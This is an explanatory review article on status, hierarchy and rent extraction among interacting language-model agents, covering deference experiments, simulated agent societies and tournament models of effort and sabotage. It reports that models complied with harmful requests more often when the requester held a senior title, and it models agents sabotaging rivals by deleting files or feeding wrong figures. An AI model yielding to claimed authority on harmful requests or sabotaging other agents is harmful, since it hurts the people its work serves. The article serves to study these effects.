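# Status competition and hierarchy among interacting language model agents

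## What status, hierarchy and rent extraction mean among language model agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions and follow instructions. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop with memory and tools, so it can open a file or run a command, look at the result and pick its next step. Many agents in one environment form a population. They may post to the same forum, draw on the same budget or harvest the same resource, so each agent's actions change what the others see or have left. Some agents usually end up with more attention, influence or resources than the rest. Researchers who work on status competition among LLM agents study how these differences arise, whether agents try to create them, and what harm they do to the group.

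Hierarchy among language model agents was for some years a question about toy worlds. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling products in which a lead agent creates subagents, divides the task among them and combines their results, as Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) describes. On a coding benchmark, these teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as a single agent, and only one of four comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in score. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, claiming tasks and sharing notes through one database.

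Those thousand agents had one owner and one goal, but coordination gets harder when agents answer to different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four environments in which several simulated users each sent their own agent to share something, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse than when a single agent served everyone. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, and struggle when they meet as long-lived peers with "no clear hierarchy between them". In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects agents with different owners to help set prices, establish conventions and decide who gets heard, mostly in exchanges that no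 person sees.

### Ranks, rank-seeking and extraction

The statement that a hierarchy has emerged among some agents can carry three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim about hierarchy among language model agents is that ranks exist. A hierarchy is a stable ordering of agents by status, power or influence, and a long enough record of which agents came out ahead of which others will establish one. A stronger claim is that the agents seek rank. Status-seeking means giving up something else of value to gain rank over others, so the experimenter has to make agents choose between the two. An agent that comes first because it does the job best is not thereby seeking status. A third claim is that the top agents extract rent from the rest, which in economics means taking a larger share of existing value without adding to it. Showing this requires an estimate of what the group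 would have produced if the top agent had behaved differently.

The researchers' prompt gave the lead agent in the Fermat project its rank from the start, so the agent held rank without seeking it. If its way of dividing the work raised the team's output, it also extracted no rent. An agent with no standing, meanwhile, can extract rent by quietly overdrawing a shared budget. Unequal outcomes therefore support the claim that ranks exist, but not that agents seek status or extract rent.

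### Status, power and office

Sociologists have long distinguished status from other forms of inequality. *The Significance of Status* (Ridgeway and Markus, 2022) follows Max Weber in separating it from wealth and power. In their account, wealth is the possession of resources that others value and will exchange for. Power comes from control over positions in the organisations that produce and distribute those resources. Status is inequality in esteem, honour and respect, and it consists in the shared opinion of others, so nobody can hold it alone.

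The distinction between power and status applies fairly well to agents. An agent has power if it controls resources, punishments or rules, whether or not other agents respect it. It has status if its rank rests on their respect or deference. For example, an agent that must approve every payment from a common budget has power, but it has very little status if the group ignores its advice on everything else. An agent whose forum posts the others keep copying has status, even if it controls nothing.

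Whether a language model can respect anything is an open question, so experimenters mostly measure deference instead, meaning that an agent changes its answer or action towards another agent's. For instance, Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, has two models rate the same film review, shows each the other's rating and counts how often each moves towards its partner's. The design comes from expectation states theory, the sociological account of how guesses about competence turn into settled rank. Deference is a reasonable but imperfect measure of status, because a model may defer for reasons other than rank, such as its partner usually being right or its training having made it agreeable. An experiment on status therefore has to hold the information fixed and vary only the standing of whoever supplies it.

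Rank can also be formal or informal. Barkett, drawing on earlier research on organisations, describes formal hierarchy as the kind set out in job titles, reporting lines and organisational charts, and informal hierarchy as the kind people form through interaction, often within minutes of meeting. The Fermat team had a formal hierarchy, because the researchers told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the 999 helpers to expect work from the lead and take questions to it. If the helpers had come to rely on one helper's notes, that helper would have had informal rank that no prompt had assigned.

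Helper agents that obey an assigned lead are following instructions, so their obedience is poor evidence that agents left alone would sort themselves into ranks. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues found that a designated team leader, together with clearly stated priorities, improved performance when agents shared a budget. This is evidence about the usefulness of having a leader, but not about whether the agents would have created that role themselves.

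### Measuring inequality

The usual measure of how unequally a population holds something (money, votes, replies on a forum) is the Gini coefficient. It is 0 when all agents hold the same amount and almost 1 when one agent out of many holds everything. The calculation takes the gap between every agent and every other agent, adds the gaps up and scales the sum:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2 n² x̄)

Here n is the number of agents, xᵢ is what agent i holds, and x̄ is the average holding. If four agents hold 1, 1, 1 and 7, the average is 2.5. The only nonzero differences are the three between the richest agent and the others. Each is 6, and the double sum counts each one twice, for a total of 36. The divisor is 2 × 16 × 2.5 = 80, so G = 36/80 = 0.45.

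The Gini coefficient has a maximum of (n − 1)/n, which is 0.75 for four agents and 0.999 for a thousand, so a Gini of 0.7 is close to total concentration in the small group but further from it in the large one. The coefficient also doesn't show which agent is on top. If four agents hold 7, 1, 1 and 1 units, the Gini is 0.45. If they took turns holding the 7, it would be 0.45 in every round, but after four rounds each agent would have collected 10 units and the Gini of the totals would be zero. A group can therefore be unequal in every round without having a hierarchy. The coefficient is also 0.45 whether the richest agent made its 7 units or took them from the others, so it cannot detect rent extraction by itself.

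### Two games

To observe extraction, experimenters need a setting in which they know exactly what each agent added and what it took. Two games from economics provide this setting in most experiments.

In the public goods game, each agent receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the agents, including those that put in nothing. Each agent also keeps the tokens it didn't contribute. Suppose there are five agents with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. If all contribute everything, the pool of 100 becomes 160 and each agent gets 32. If one agent contributes nothing while the other four contribute everything, the pool of 80 becomes 128 and each agent gets 25.6. The agent that contributed nothing also keeps its original 20, so it ends with 45.6.

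| Agents contributing all 20 tokens | Each contributor ends with | Each holdout ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | – | 160 |
| 4 | 25.6 | 45.6 | 148 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 26.4 | 112 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 100 |

A contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total but returns only 1.6/5 = 0.32 to the agent that gave it up. An agent that cares only about its own tokens therefore does best by keeping them all, whatever the others do. If every agent does this, each finishes with 20 tokens instead of 32. The lone holdout in the second row is close to the simplest case of rent extraction, because it collects 25.6 tokens from a pool to which it added none.

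In the common-pool game, agents draw on a stock that renews itself but that overuse destroys, such as fish in a lake. Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 fish, and whatever remains after each round's catch doubles up to that limit. If each agent takes 10, 50 fish remain and the stock returns to 100, so they can continue indefinitely. If one agent takes 20 each round while the others take 10, the stock falls to 40 and recovers to 80. The next round leaves 20, which recovers to 40. In the third round the agents try to take 60 fish, but there are only 40. If they split those in proportion to what each tried to take, the lake is empty and the agent taking 20 finishes with about 53 fish, while the others have about 27 each. Had it stayed at 10, it would have had 60 by the sixth round.

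Harm in the common-pool game thus carries over from one round to the next, unlike in the public goods game. In both games, the agents need one another to produce the total but compete over how it is divided. Ridgeway and Markus think status exists to manage this situation among people. An experimenter can also easily add power to either game by giving one agent the right to fine the others or set their quotas, then observe whether it uses that right to raise the total or its own share.

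### From pecking orders to artificial towns

Artificial agents had already formed ranks without any human text to learn them from. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learners, small neural networks that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Six agents at a time played in an environment called Chicken Coop, which split them into random pairs in every episode. Each pair played one round of Chicken, with each agent choosing "hawk" or "dove". A hawk that met a dove earned 5 and the dove lost 2. Two doves earned nothing, and two hawks lost 10 each. An agent could observe only which opponent it faced.

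In each of 300 separately trained populations, the agents settled into a pecking order, with every pair agreeing in effect on who would play hawk. The orders were arbitrary. Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible orders, and the 300 populations arrived at 248 different ones, of which only 17 contained a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A). Once an order had formed, the agents enforced it by playing hawk against subordinates that tried hawk, so that both lost 10. An order could also pass to new agents. When Rachum and colleagues put two trained agents in with four untrained ones, the newcomers typically reproduced 80% of the old relationships among themselves, where chance would have given half. The hierarchy depended on agents recognizing each other, and it weakened as the experimenters added more noise to the opponent's identity.

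Chicken Coop is a clear example of a hierarchy among agents that don't value rank itself. The learners maximised their score, and top-ranked agents scored higher, but rank was not part of the reward. Whether the top agents extracted anything from the others depends on the baseline. With these payoffs, a perfectly linear hierarchy gives its six members average scores of 5, 3.6, 2.2, 0.8, −0.6 and −2 per game. If the agents could not tell one another apart, the stable outcome would be for each to play hawk 5 times in 13, for an average of about −0.77. Compared with that outcome, the hierarchy benefits everyone except the agent at the bottom. Compared with a group in which everyone plays dove and scores zero, the top four gain at the expense of the bottom two. Rachum and colleagues suggested that groups of LLM agents might benefit from similar hierarchies.

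*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) placed 25 LLM agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent started with a paragraph describing its character and kept a running memory of what it saw and heard. Over two days of game time, news that Sam was running for mayor spread from him to eight agents. Word of a Valentine's Day party reached thirteen, five of whom turned up, though the experimenters had scripted none of them to go. Information and attention clearly spread unevenly, but there was little rivalry. Park and colleagues found the agents too cooperative, if anything, and attributed this to instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests. The party's host rarely turned down a suggestion and gradually took on other characters' interests. A crude count would treat this as a lot of deference, but very little of it need have anything to do with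 status.

*Project Sid* (2024), by the AI developer Altera, placed populations of between 10 and more than 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. Thirty agents with identical personalities and a common goal sorted themselves into farmers, miners, guards and other lasting roles, which is a division of labour but not a ranking. A 50-agent run came closer to a ranking, as extroverted characters drew more incoming social ties than introverted ones. In a third experiment, 25 taxpayers voted on their own tax law alongside three influencers. When the influencers were anti-tax, the taxpayers cut the rate from 20% to between 5 and 10%, and then paid about 9%. The influencers swayed the rules without holding office, but the experimenters had assigned them that role, just as they had written the extroverts' personalities. The limitations *Project Sid* lists include that the agents lack robust drives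 such as survival or community, and that models built on human knowledge cannot show institutions emerging from nothing. Later platforms ran for longer, including the one in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), which ran for 15 days, but it is still hard to separate what the agents brought about from what the designers or the training text put there.

### Four views

Researchers hold roughly four views on what causes status behaviour and hierarchy among agents. One is that models learn status behaviour from human writing and reproduce it when a situation or job title prompts it. Another attributes it to incentives, since agents rewarded for their rank relative to one another will put effort into winning, or into making others lose, instead of the work. A third holds that ranks can form without such a motive, because agents that already have attention attract more of it and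 small early leads grow. Sceptics reply that much of the reported hierarchy comes from the prompt, the choice of measure or chance, and that researchers should not call it emergent until they have compared it with a null model, a simulated or shuffled baseline that shows what would have appeared anyway.

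## The view that models learned status behaviour from human text

Human writing often reflects rank. People write differently to a manager than to an intern, lawyers in court transcripts defer to judges, and privates in war novels rarely contradict generals. A model that learns to predict the next word will pick up these patterns, because knowing who is speaking to whom helps predict what comes next. A prompt that calls one agent the team leader and another the trainee should then be enough to bring out the matching behaviour, even if the agents aren't rewarded for rank and don't care about it.

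This view is probably at least partly right, and it makes predictions that experiments could contradict. Changing only an agent's title should change which agent gives way. Rank should affect details that no prompt mentions, such as the pronouns agents use. And models should respond more strongly to ranks that are common in human writing than to ranks that developers invented for chatbots.

### Expectation states theory

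The sociological theory behind much of this work began as an attempt to explain why people who join a small group as equals to work on a shared task soon become unequal in how much they speak and how often they get their way. The inequality tends to follow traits that members bring to the group, such as gender, race or occupation, even when these have nothing to do with the task.

Suppose a jury includes a surgeon and a bus driver. The other jurors know their jobs, and society ranks surgeons above bus drivers. Surgical skill doesn't help in judging whether a witness lied, but the jurors still expect the surgeon's contributions to be better. In expectation states theory, this guess about competence is called a performance expectation. Because of it, the others ask for the surgeon's opinion more often, judge the surgeon's suggestions more favourably and give way when they disagree. The bus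 driver shares the expectation and speaks less confidently. By the end, the surgeon has said more and won more arguments, which seems to confirm the jurors' expectation.

As Barkett recounts, the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues tested the middle of this chain in 1972 on pairs of enlisted men from the Air Force. They kept the two men apart and told each that his partner held a different rank, so that some believed they were working with an officer. The men then judged whether each of a series of rectangles contained more black or more white, a task so ambiguous that either answer was about equally likely. Each man made a choice, saw what his partner had supposedly chosen and chose again. Although rank was irrelevant to the task, men who thought their partner was an officer changed their answers more often.

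### Two models and a film review

In Barkett's film-review experiment, two language model instances replaced the airmen. They rated each review's sentiment from 0 (completely negative) to 1 (completely positive), and read a description of their partner before seeing its rating. Like Berger's instructions, the prompt for the final rating presented taking advice as legitimate and accuracy as the goal. Barkett counted a move of more than 0.01 towards the partner's first rating as deference. For pairs of unequal status, the prompts described one instance as a "senior expert and team leader" and the other as a "junior trainee". Barkett ran each of six conditions about 500 times, with a new pair each time. Some pairs were two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, and others combined GPT-4.1-nano with the older and weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

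| Partner of GPT-4.1-nano | Titles (GPT-4.1-nano / partner) | GPT-4.1-nano defers | Partner defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | Senior / junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| Another copy | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Senior / junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Junior / senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 75.8% | 75.4% |

Between identical models, the titles affected deference as the theory predicts. The junior deferred about 15 percentage points more often than models in a pair with equal status, and the senior about 18 points less often. In the mixed pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 74 to 78% of trials whatever its title, while GPT-4.1-nano's rate fell from about 76% to 37% when it was the senior. The titles had almost no effect when the weaker model was the senior.

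Barkett concludes that ability dominates status, perhaps because a weaker model treats disagreement with a stronger one as a sign of its own error. This is hard to reconcile with the last two rows of the table, where the stronger model deferred to the weaker one as often as the weaker deferred to the stronger. The published prompts also do not name the partner's model, so each instance had only one number from which to judge its partner's ability.

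A simpler explanation fits better. Two copies of the same model will often give nearly the same rating, which leaves little room for deference, and Barkett's rate includes trials in which the two agreed from the start. Two different models disagree more often, so both have more occasions to change their ratings. The reversal may then have failed because GPT-3.5-turbo didn't react to any title and GPT-4.1-nano was already deferring about as often as it could. On this reading, the experiment shows that one of two small models, both old by 2026, responds to titles and the other doesn't, and it provides little evidence about ability.

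Barkett's pilot study is harder to reconcile with the view that models learned status behaviour from human text. When the prompts gave only credentials, such as a doctorate and 18 years of experience, the gap in deference was 6 points and not statistically significant (p = .23). The 35-point gap appeared only after Barkett rewrote the prompts to name a leader and state whose judgment took precedence, a statement that Berger's airmen did not need. Barkett suggests that the models were following an instruction about how to weigh two sources, which developers train them to do, rather than responding to a social signal.

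Barkett also says that language models, unlike humans, don't carry prestige from one field into another. The experiment can't show this, because the titles always concerned expertise in the task itself. Berger's approach would test it, by calling one film reviewer a colonel and seeing whether the other defers.

### Who holds firm

The largest shift in Barkett's table came from the senior model refusing to change its position, and the same pattern appears in longer conversations. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss which of two pieces of writing was better, a question that seldom has a right answer. One agent was always called "General Public". The other had one of nine titles, such as Judge, Mentor or Expert, and its instructions were otherwise identical. Over 12 turns, the researchers tracked how often the "General Public" agent's verdict matched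 its partner's initial verdict.

With GPT-4o and one set of texts, agreement with a Specialist, Expert or Attorney rose by 6 to 10 points between the first and fourth turns, while agreement with a Judge fell from 86.3% to 85.0%. With DeepSeek R1 and the other set, the ordinary agents' agreement with all three kinds of expert rose from 90–93% to 100%. Some of this would probably happen between any two agents that talk for long enough, so the differences between titles are more informative than the rise itself. Choi and colleagues found that the titled agents mostly kept their positions while the ordinary ones stayed flexible. When a titled agent was neutral, its partner didn't follow it.

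Models don't reliably distinguish authority from accuracy. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that labelling a source as an authority made models more likely to choose the answer it endorsed, whether that answer was right or wrong. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, studied this in medicine by attributing wrong hints to people of varying expertise. Trusting a doctor over a layman on a medical question is sensible when there is no other evidence, so this deference is an error only if the model could have worked out the answer itself. But it means that an agent with an impressive title can spread a mistake further than an agent without one.

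### Pronouns, persuasion and obedience

Deference in Barkett's main experiment could be instruction-following, because the prompt specified whose judgment counted. Pronouns make a better test because people rarely give instructions about them. Among people, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than those below them. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) looked for this and three other effects of rank in six models. They used 14 pairs of roles, including principal and teacher, head chef and sous chef, and bishop and priest, and created detailed characters for each role. Human annotators judged that 96.5% of the resulting character pairs differed in status.

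In the pronoun test, the two characters worked together on a task. In the persuasion test, one tried to change the other's mind on a subject such as health or finance. In the obedience test, one asked the other for something a model should refuse. GPT-5 judged whether the persuasion had succeeded or the other character had complied.

| Model | "I" words, senior minus junior (points) | "We" words, senior minus junior (points) | Persuasion succeeds: junior / senior persuader | Harmful request succeeds: junior / senior requester |
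|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.06 | +0.16 | 20.5% / 26.6% | 7.0% / 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | about 0 | about 0 | 25.0% / 30.9% | 8.1% / 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Medium | +0.01 | +0.04 | 18.3% / 24.7% | 6.4% / 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.09 | +0.17 | 16.9% / 18.5% | 5.8% / 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.66 | +0.72 | 19.5% / 23.2% | 6.1% / 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | −0.38 | +0.56 | 15.7% / 18.2% | 5.2% / 7.4% |

The pronoun figures are percentages of all words spoken, so the differences for the two GPT models are quite large. "I", "me" and "my" made up 2.32% of the words spoken by GPT-4.1's juniors and 1.66% of those spoken by its seniors. The Llama models showed the same pattern faintly, and Qwen and Phi didn't show it.

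The fourth effect is language coordination, the tendency to drift towards a partner's style, which people of lower rank do more. Vijjini and colleagues measured it with eight classes of small words, such as articles and prepositions. They first recorded how often speakers used each class with someone of the same rank, such as two principals or two teachers talking to each other. They then counted the classes in which a speaker in a mixed pair came closer to the partner's usual rate than to their own. The four open models coordinated on 6 to 7 of the eight classes, but seniors did so almost as much as juniors, and the difference was not statistically significant. The GPT models scored about 4, roughly the score expected with no coordination.

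Persuasion and obedience moved in the predicted direction in all six models, by 1.6 to 6.4 points for persuasion and 2.0 to 3.7 for harmful requests. These effects are modest, though GPT-4.1 still complied with harmful requests about 60% more often when the requester was senior rather than junior. The scoring is a weak point. Human annotators agreed with the GPT-5 judge in about 80% of cases, and a judge that had also learned that bosses get their way might be biased towards scoring their attempts as successful. The gaps also narrowed slightly over a conversation. Qwen's persuasion gap, for example, fell from 5.9 points at the fifth turn to 5.1 at the fifteenth.

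Rank influenced larger models less. The persuasion gap fell from 6.1 points in the smaller Llama to 1.6 in the larger one, and from 4.7 in the smaller Qwen to 1.8 in the larger one. However, the pronoun effect was strongest in the GPT models. More capable models may be better at sounding like a boss or a subordinate but less easily persuaded by rank, although six models are too few to establish that.

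Vijjini and colleagues also told the models to suppress each effect. Attempts to persuade GPT-5 then succeeded less than 2% of the time for both ranks, and it complied with almost no harmful requests. But its pronoun use hardly changed. The gap in "I" words fell from 0.38 to 0.31 points, and the gap in "we" words grew from 0.56 to 0.69. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view, because a habit that persists after an explicit instruction to drop it looks much more like something the model learned than a response to the prompt.

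### Does it come from pretraining?

A model learns from human text mainly in pretraining, the long first stage of training. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers and on preferences between answers. If status behaviour comes from human writing, the model should show it before fine-tuning.

Vijjini and colleagues compared versions of Mistral 7B and OLMo 32B trained on example answers with versions also trained on preferences. The persuasion gap barely differed (3.4 against 3.8 points for Mistral, 2.7 against 2.9 for OLMo), and they infer that it arises mostly in pretraining. But every version had already been fine-tuned, so the comparison can rule out only preference training as the main source of the gap. If anything, the pronoun results suggest that preference training does have an effect. In both models the difference in "I" words became statistically significant only after preference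 training, and in OLMo it had previously run opposite to the expected direction.

Conflicts between instructions provide a less direct test. Developers train chatbots to give the system prompt, which the company writes, priority over the user's message. That ranking is rare in ordinary human writing, while workplace hierarchies are common in it. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models contradictory instructions and found that framings based on authority, expertise or consensus influenced them more than whether an instruction came from the system prompt or the user. They suggest that models learn social structures during pretraining, and that these can outweigh later training.

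Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, studied the internal activity of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it handled such conflicts. Each of the dataset's 120,000 prompts contained two incompatible demands, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. The higher-ranking demand came from the system prompt, a chief executive, the journal *Nature* or a majority of professionals. Zeng trained simple classifiers called linear probes to predict from this activity which demand the model would obey. The probes for the three social rankings (executive, journal and majority) relied on similar patterns of activity, while the probe for conflicts between system prompt and user relied on a nearly unrelated pattern.

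Zeng also measured how much each demand contributed to the first word of the reply. The majority's demand outweighed the minority's in 71% of cases, but the system's outweighed the user's in only 6.5%. This would be expected if the model had learned social rank in general but never connected it to the system's authority over the user. However, position could explain some of the difference, because the social conflicts put both demands in the user's message, while the system's demand comes earlier and separately. Zeng also notes that further training on such conflicts made GPT-3.5 Turbo follow the intended order better, so developers can at least partly override what models learn in pretraining.

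### A simulated village

In all these experiments the researchers assigned the ranks. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, tried to let ranks form on their own. They drew on the Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong, who described rural society as circles of obligation around each person, strongest among close kin and weaker further out. Their simulation had 18 agents, mostly running on DeepSeek-V3. Twelve belonged to two clans of six, and the other six had no family. In each of 30 rounds the agents formed communities and made speeches, and each proposed how to divide labour between itself and up to three others. Each agent then decided for itself what to produce, and the community pooled the goods and shared them out. No agent held office or could punish another.

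Ji and colleagues measured an agent's authority by how closely others' work matched what it had proposed for them. Authority stayed unequal throughout. The number of proposals an agent made to others predicted its authority (a standardised coefficient of about 0.8, where 1 would mean that the two rise in step), while wealth, elaborate speeches and closeness to others added little. Of all proposals, 34.2% were within a clan, 34.3% were between clan members and unaligned agents, and only 6.9% were between the two clans. When all agents had the same skills, authority also went disproportionately to clan members who felt close to their community, which Ji and colleagues interpreted as a centre and a periphery. This pattern disappeared when each group specialised in a different good.

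The authority result is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that proposed nothing to others scored zero by definition, which creates part of the link between proposing and authority. An agent also scored well if it proposed what the others were going to do anyway. The evidence for a centre and periphery is even weaker. The coefficient for the combination of family and closeness is 0.603 in the main analysis, but for the same model in a later comparison, also with equal skills, it is 0.070 and not significant.

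The experiment's design was also partly responsible for the status behaviour. After every round, the prompts told each agent to rate the others' actions for "status-conferral" and "power-assertion", and to judge their conduct morally. When Ji and colleagues removed these steps, along with the record of who felt close to whom, average authority fell by 70% with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini and by 39% with a small Gemini model. They take this as evidence that the order came from the agents' architecture and not from their training. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini are identical to the last digit on four measures, which makes the replication across three models less convincing. Taken at face value, the result still counts against a strong version of the learned-from-text view, because the same models, with the same training, produced much less authority once the prompts stopped asking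 about status and moral conduct.

### Deferring to rank and wanting it

Rachum and colleagues' reinforcement learners formed pecking orders without any human text, but they had to fight to establish them. Human text could give agents a convention that they share before they meet. Two copies of a model trained on a lot of text about managers and trainees don't need to work out which of them should give way in those roles.

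These findings don't show that agents want rank. Barkett's senior model held its position after the prompt told it that it was the leader, and the head chefs and bishops in Vijjini and colleagues' conversations were models playing roles. No agent in either study could gain or lose rank, let alone give something up for it. The village agents could gain influence, but they gave up nothing by making a proposal, and an agent may propose a division of labour only because the work needs dividing.

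The argument that models learned status behaviour from human text predicts much less about ambition than about deference. Novels and memoirs are as full of ambition as of deference, but they are also full of modesty and scorn for social climbers, and we can't tell from this which a model will reproduce when it hasn't been given a role. Only tests of envy and competitiveness, in which an agent can give something up to get ahead of another, directly measure whether models seek status.

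The claim about deference is easier to test. Barkett proposes training models on text without the social psychology literature, to rule out that they are repeating Berger's published findings. The training text would still include novels and office emails, which matter more to the view that models learned deference from human text. A simpler experiment would give agents made-up titles and tell them which title ranks higher. If a "senior blicket" got as much deference as a senior expert, the models would be following an instruction. If real titles produced more deference, or produced it without any stated ranking, the difference would be a fair measure of what the models had learned from people.

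## The view that paying by rank produces rivalry and waste

Economists have a theory of rivalry that doesn't require agents to care about rank for its own sake. It assumes only that agents pursue a reward and that the reward depends on how they do compared with others. Suppose an operator sets two coding agents the same task and gives the next job to whichever passes more tests. Each agent can improve its chances by passing more tests itself or by making the other pass fewer.

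The theory comes from work on pay, promotion and lobbying among people. It predicts how much effort and sabotage a rank-based reward will produce, and how much of the prize's value contestants will use up competing for it.

### A tournament between two agents

A tournament pays by rank rather than by amount produced. Lazear and Rosen (1981) introduced the standard model in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. They wanted to explain, among other things, why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not. The prospect of that raise may have made all the vice-presidents work harder for years.

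In the model, two workers each produce an output

q = e + ε

where e is effort and ε is luck, which averages zero and is independent for each worker. (In the original, e is investment in skill over a career.) Whoever produces more receives W₁ and the other receives W₂, however close the result. Effort costs C(e), and each extra unit costs more than the last.

Agent 1 wins if e₁ + ε₁ is greater than e₂ + ε₂, or in other words if the difference in luck, ε₂ − ε₁, is smaller than e₁ − e₂. Let g be the probability density of that difference in luck. A little extra effort changes the result only when the agent was about to lose by a hair, and the density gives the chance of that per unit of effort. The gain from another unit is therefore (W₁ − W₂) × g(e₁ − e₂), and the agent keeps adding effort until this equals the marginal cost, C′(e₁). Two identical agents choose the same effort, so e₁ − e₂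 is zero and

C′(e) = (W₁ − W₂) g(0) = k

The product k measures the strength of the incentive. It depends on the gap between the prizes, not their size. Adding 10 to both prizes may lead more agents to enter, but it won't make them try harder.

For example, suppose effort costs e²/2, so its marginal cost is e, and each unit of output is worth 1. The ideal effort is 1, since effort beyond that adds more cost than output. If each agent's luck is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the difference in luck has a density of 1/2 at zero, and a prize gap of 2 gives k = 1. An operator who pays out the full value of the expected output offers 2 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Both agents put in an effort of 1 and each wins half the time, so each expects a prize of 1 minus an effort cost of 1/2, a net gain of 1/2.

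A piece rate of 1 per unit of output would give the same effort and the same expected payoff. This equivalence is Lazear and Rosen's main result, and it holds whenever agents don't mind risk. An earlier working paper with the same title (Lazear and Rosen, 1979) extends it to any number of players. The reason for choosing rank pay must then be practical, and Lazear and Rosen's was that it is often easier to see which of two people did better than to measure how much each produced. Operators of LLM agents face the same problem, because a judge can usually choose between two reports, but putting a value on either is much harder.

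Paying by rank also gives identical agents unequal pay. The two in the example worked equally hard, yet one got 2 and the other got nothing. But the winner was random, so the wins would even out over many rounds and no hierarchy would form.

### Luck, shared and separate

Luck weakens the incentive, because effort is less likely to decide the result. If luck in the example ranged from −2 to 2, the density at zero would fall to 1/4 and the gap would have to double to 4. With less luck, a smaller gap is enough. But if luck ranges over less than ±1/2, the gap that gives k = 1 is below 1 and the losing prize is above 1/2, so an agent does better by doing nothing and collecting the losing prize than by competing. Lazear and Rosen therefore conclude that contests work only where chance plays a significant part. A contest between two copies of a model on a test with little randomness may not meet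 this condition.

Unequal ability weakens the incentive too. If one agent starts with a lead of 1 unit of output, the relevant density in the example falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so k halves for both agents. Extra effort by either one is then less likely to change which of them ranks higher.

Rank pay does have an advantage when agents share the same luck, or "common shock". If this week's bugs are unusually hard, every coding agent will fix fewer of them. They all earn less under a piece rate, but their ranking doesn't change. The same goes for a judge that marks everybody harshly. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (Green and Stokey, 1983) compares the best tournament with the best contracts that pay each agent on its own output alone, for agents who dislike risk. The contracts are better when there is no common shock, because a tournament exposes each agent to its rivals' luck as well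 as its own. If the common shock varies enough, the tournament is better. With enough agents, it does as well as a scheme run by someone who can observe the shock directly, because an agent's rank in a large group very accurately reflects how it did apart from the shock.

This argument for tournaments depends on risk aversion, and it is unclear whether LLM agents are risk-averse. An operator deciding which agent to keep would still benefit from a comparison that removes the effect of task difficulty. Some methods for training language models already do this in a similar way, scoring each of a model's answers against the average of its other answers to the same question so that a hard question doesn't count against the model. Unlike those answers, however, agents in a shared codebase can interfere with one another.

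### Adding sabotage

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, found that when pay depends on comparisons between workers, compressing it somewhat is efficient because this reduces uncooperative behaviour. He defines sabotage as any costly action by one worker that lowers another's output. By this definition, an agent could sabotage a rival by deleting its file, feeding it a wrong figure or withholding a useful note. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in their survey *Sabotage in Contests*, distinguish sabotage, from which the saboteur expects to profit, from punishment, which usually responds to a broken norm or unfairness, and from nastiness, which need not bring any material gain.

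The trouble is that lowering a rival's output by one unit improves an agent's position exactly as much as raising its own by one. The marginal gain from sabotage is therefore k as well, and whatever k buys in effort, it also buys in sabotage. Suppose that reducing the rival's output by s costs s², so that the marginal cost is 2s. Each agent then chooses

e = k and s = k/2

Each also loses k/2 of its output to the other. What remains per agent, after all costs, is

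(e − s) − e²/2 − s² = k/2 − 3k²/4

| Incentive k | Effort | Sabotage | Output left | Cost of effort and sabotage | Surplus per agent | Surplus if sabotage were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/18 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 4/9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 1/2 |

The best k is 1 without sabotage and 1/3 with it. If there is sabotage and the operator keeps the prize gap that was best without it, the group uses up more than it makes. The sabotage doesn't affect who wins, because both agents do the same amount.

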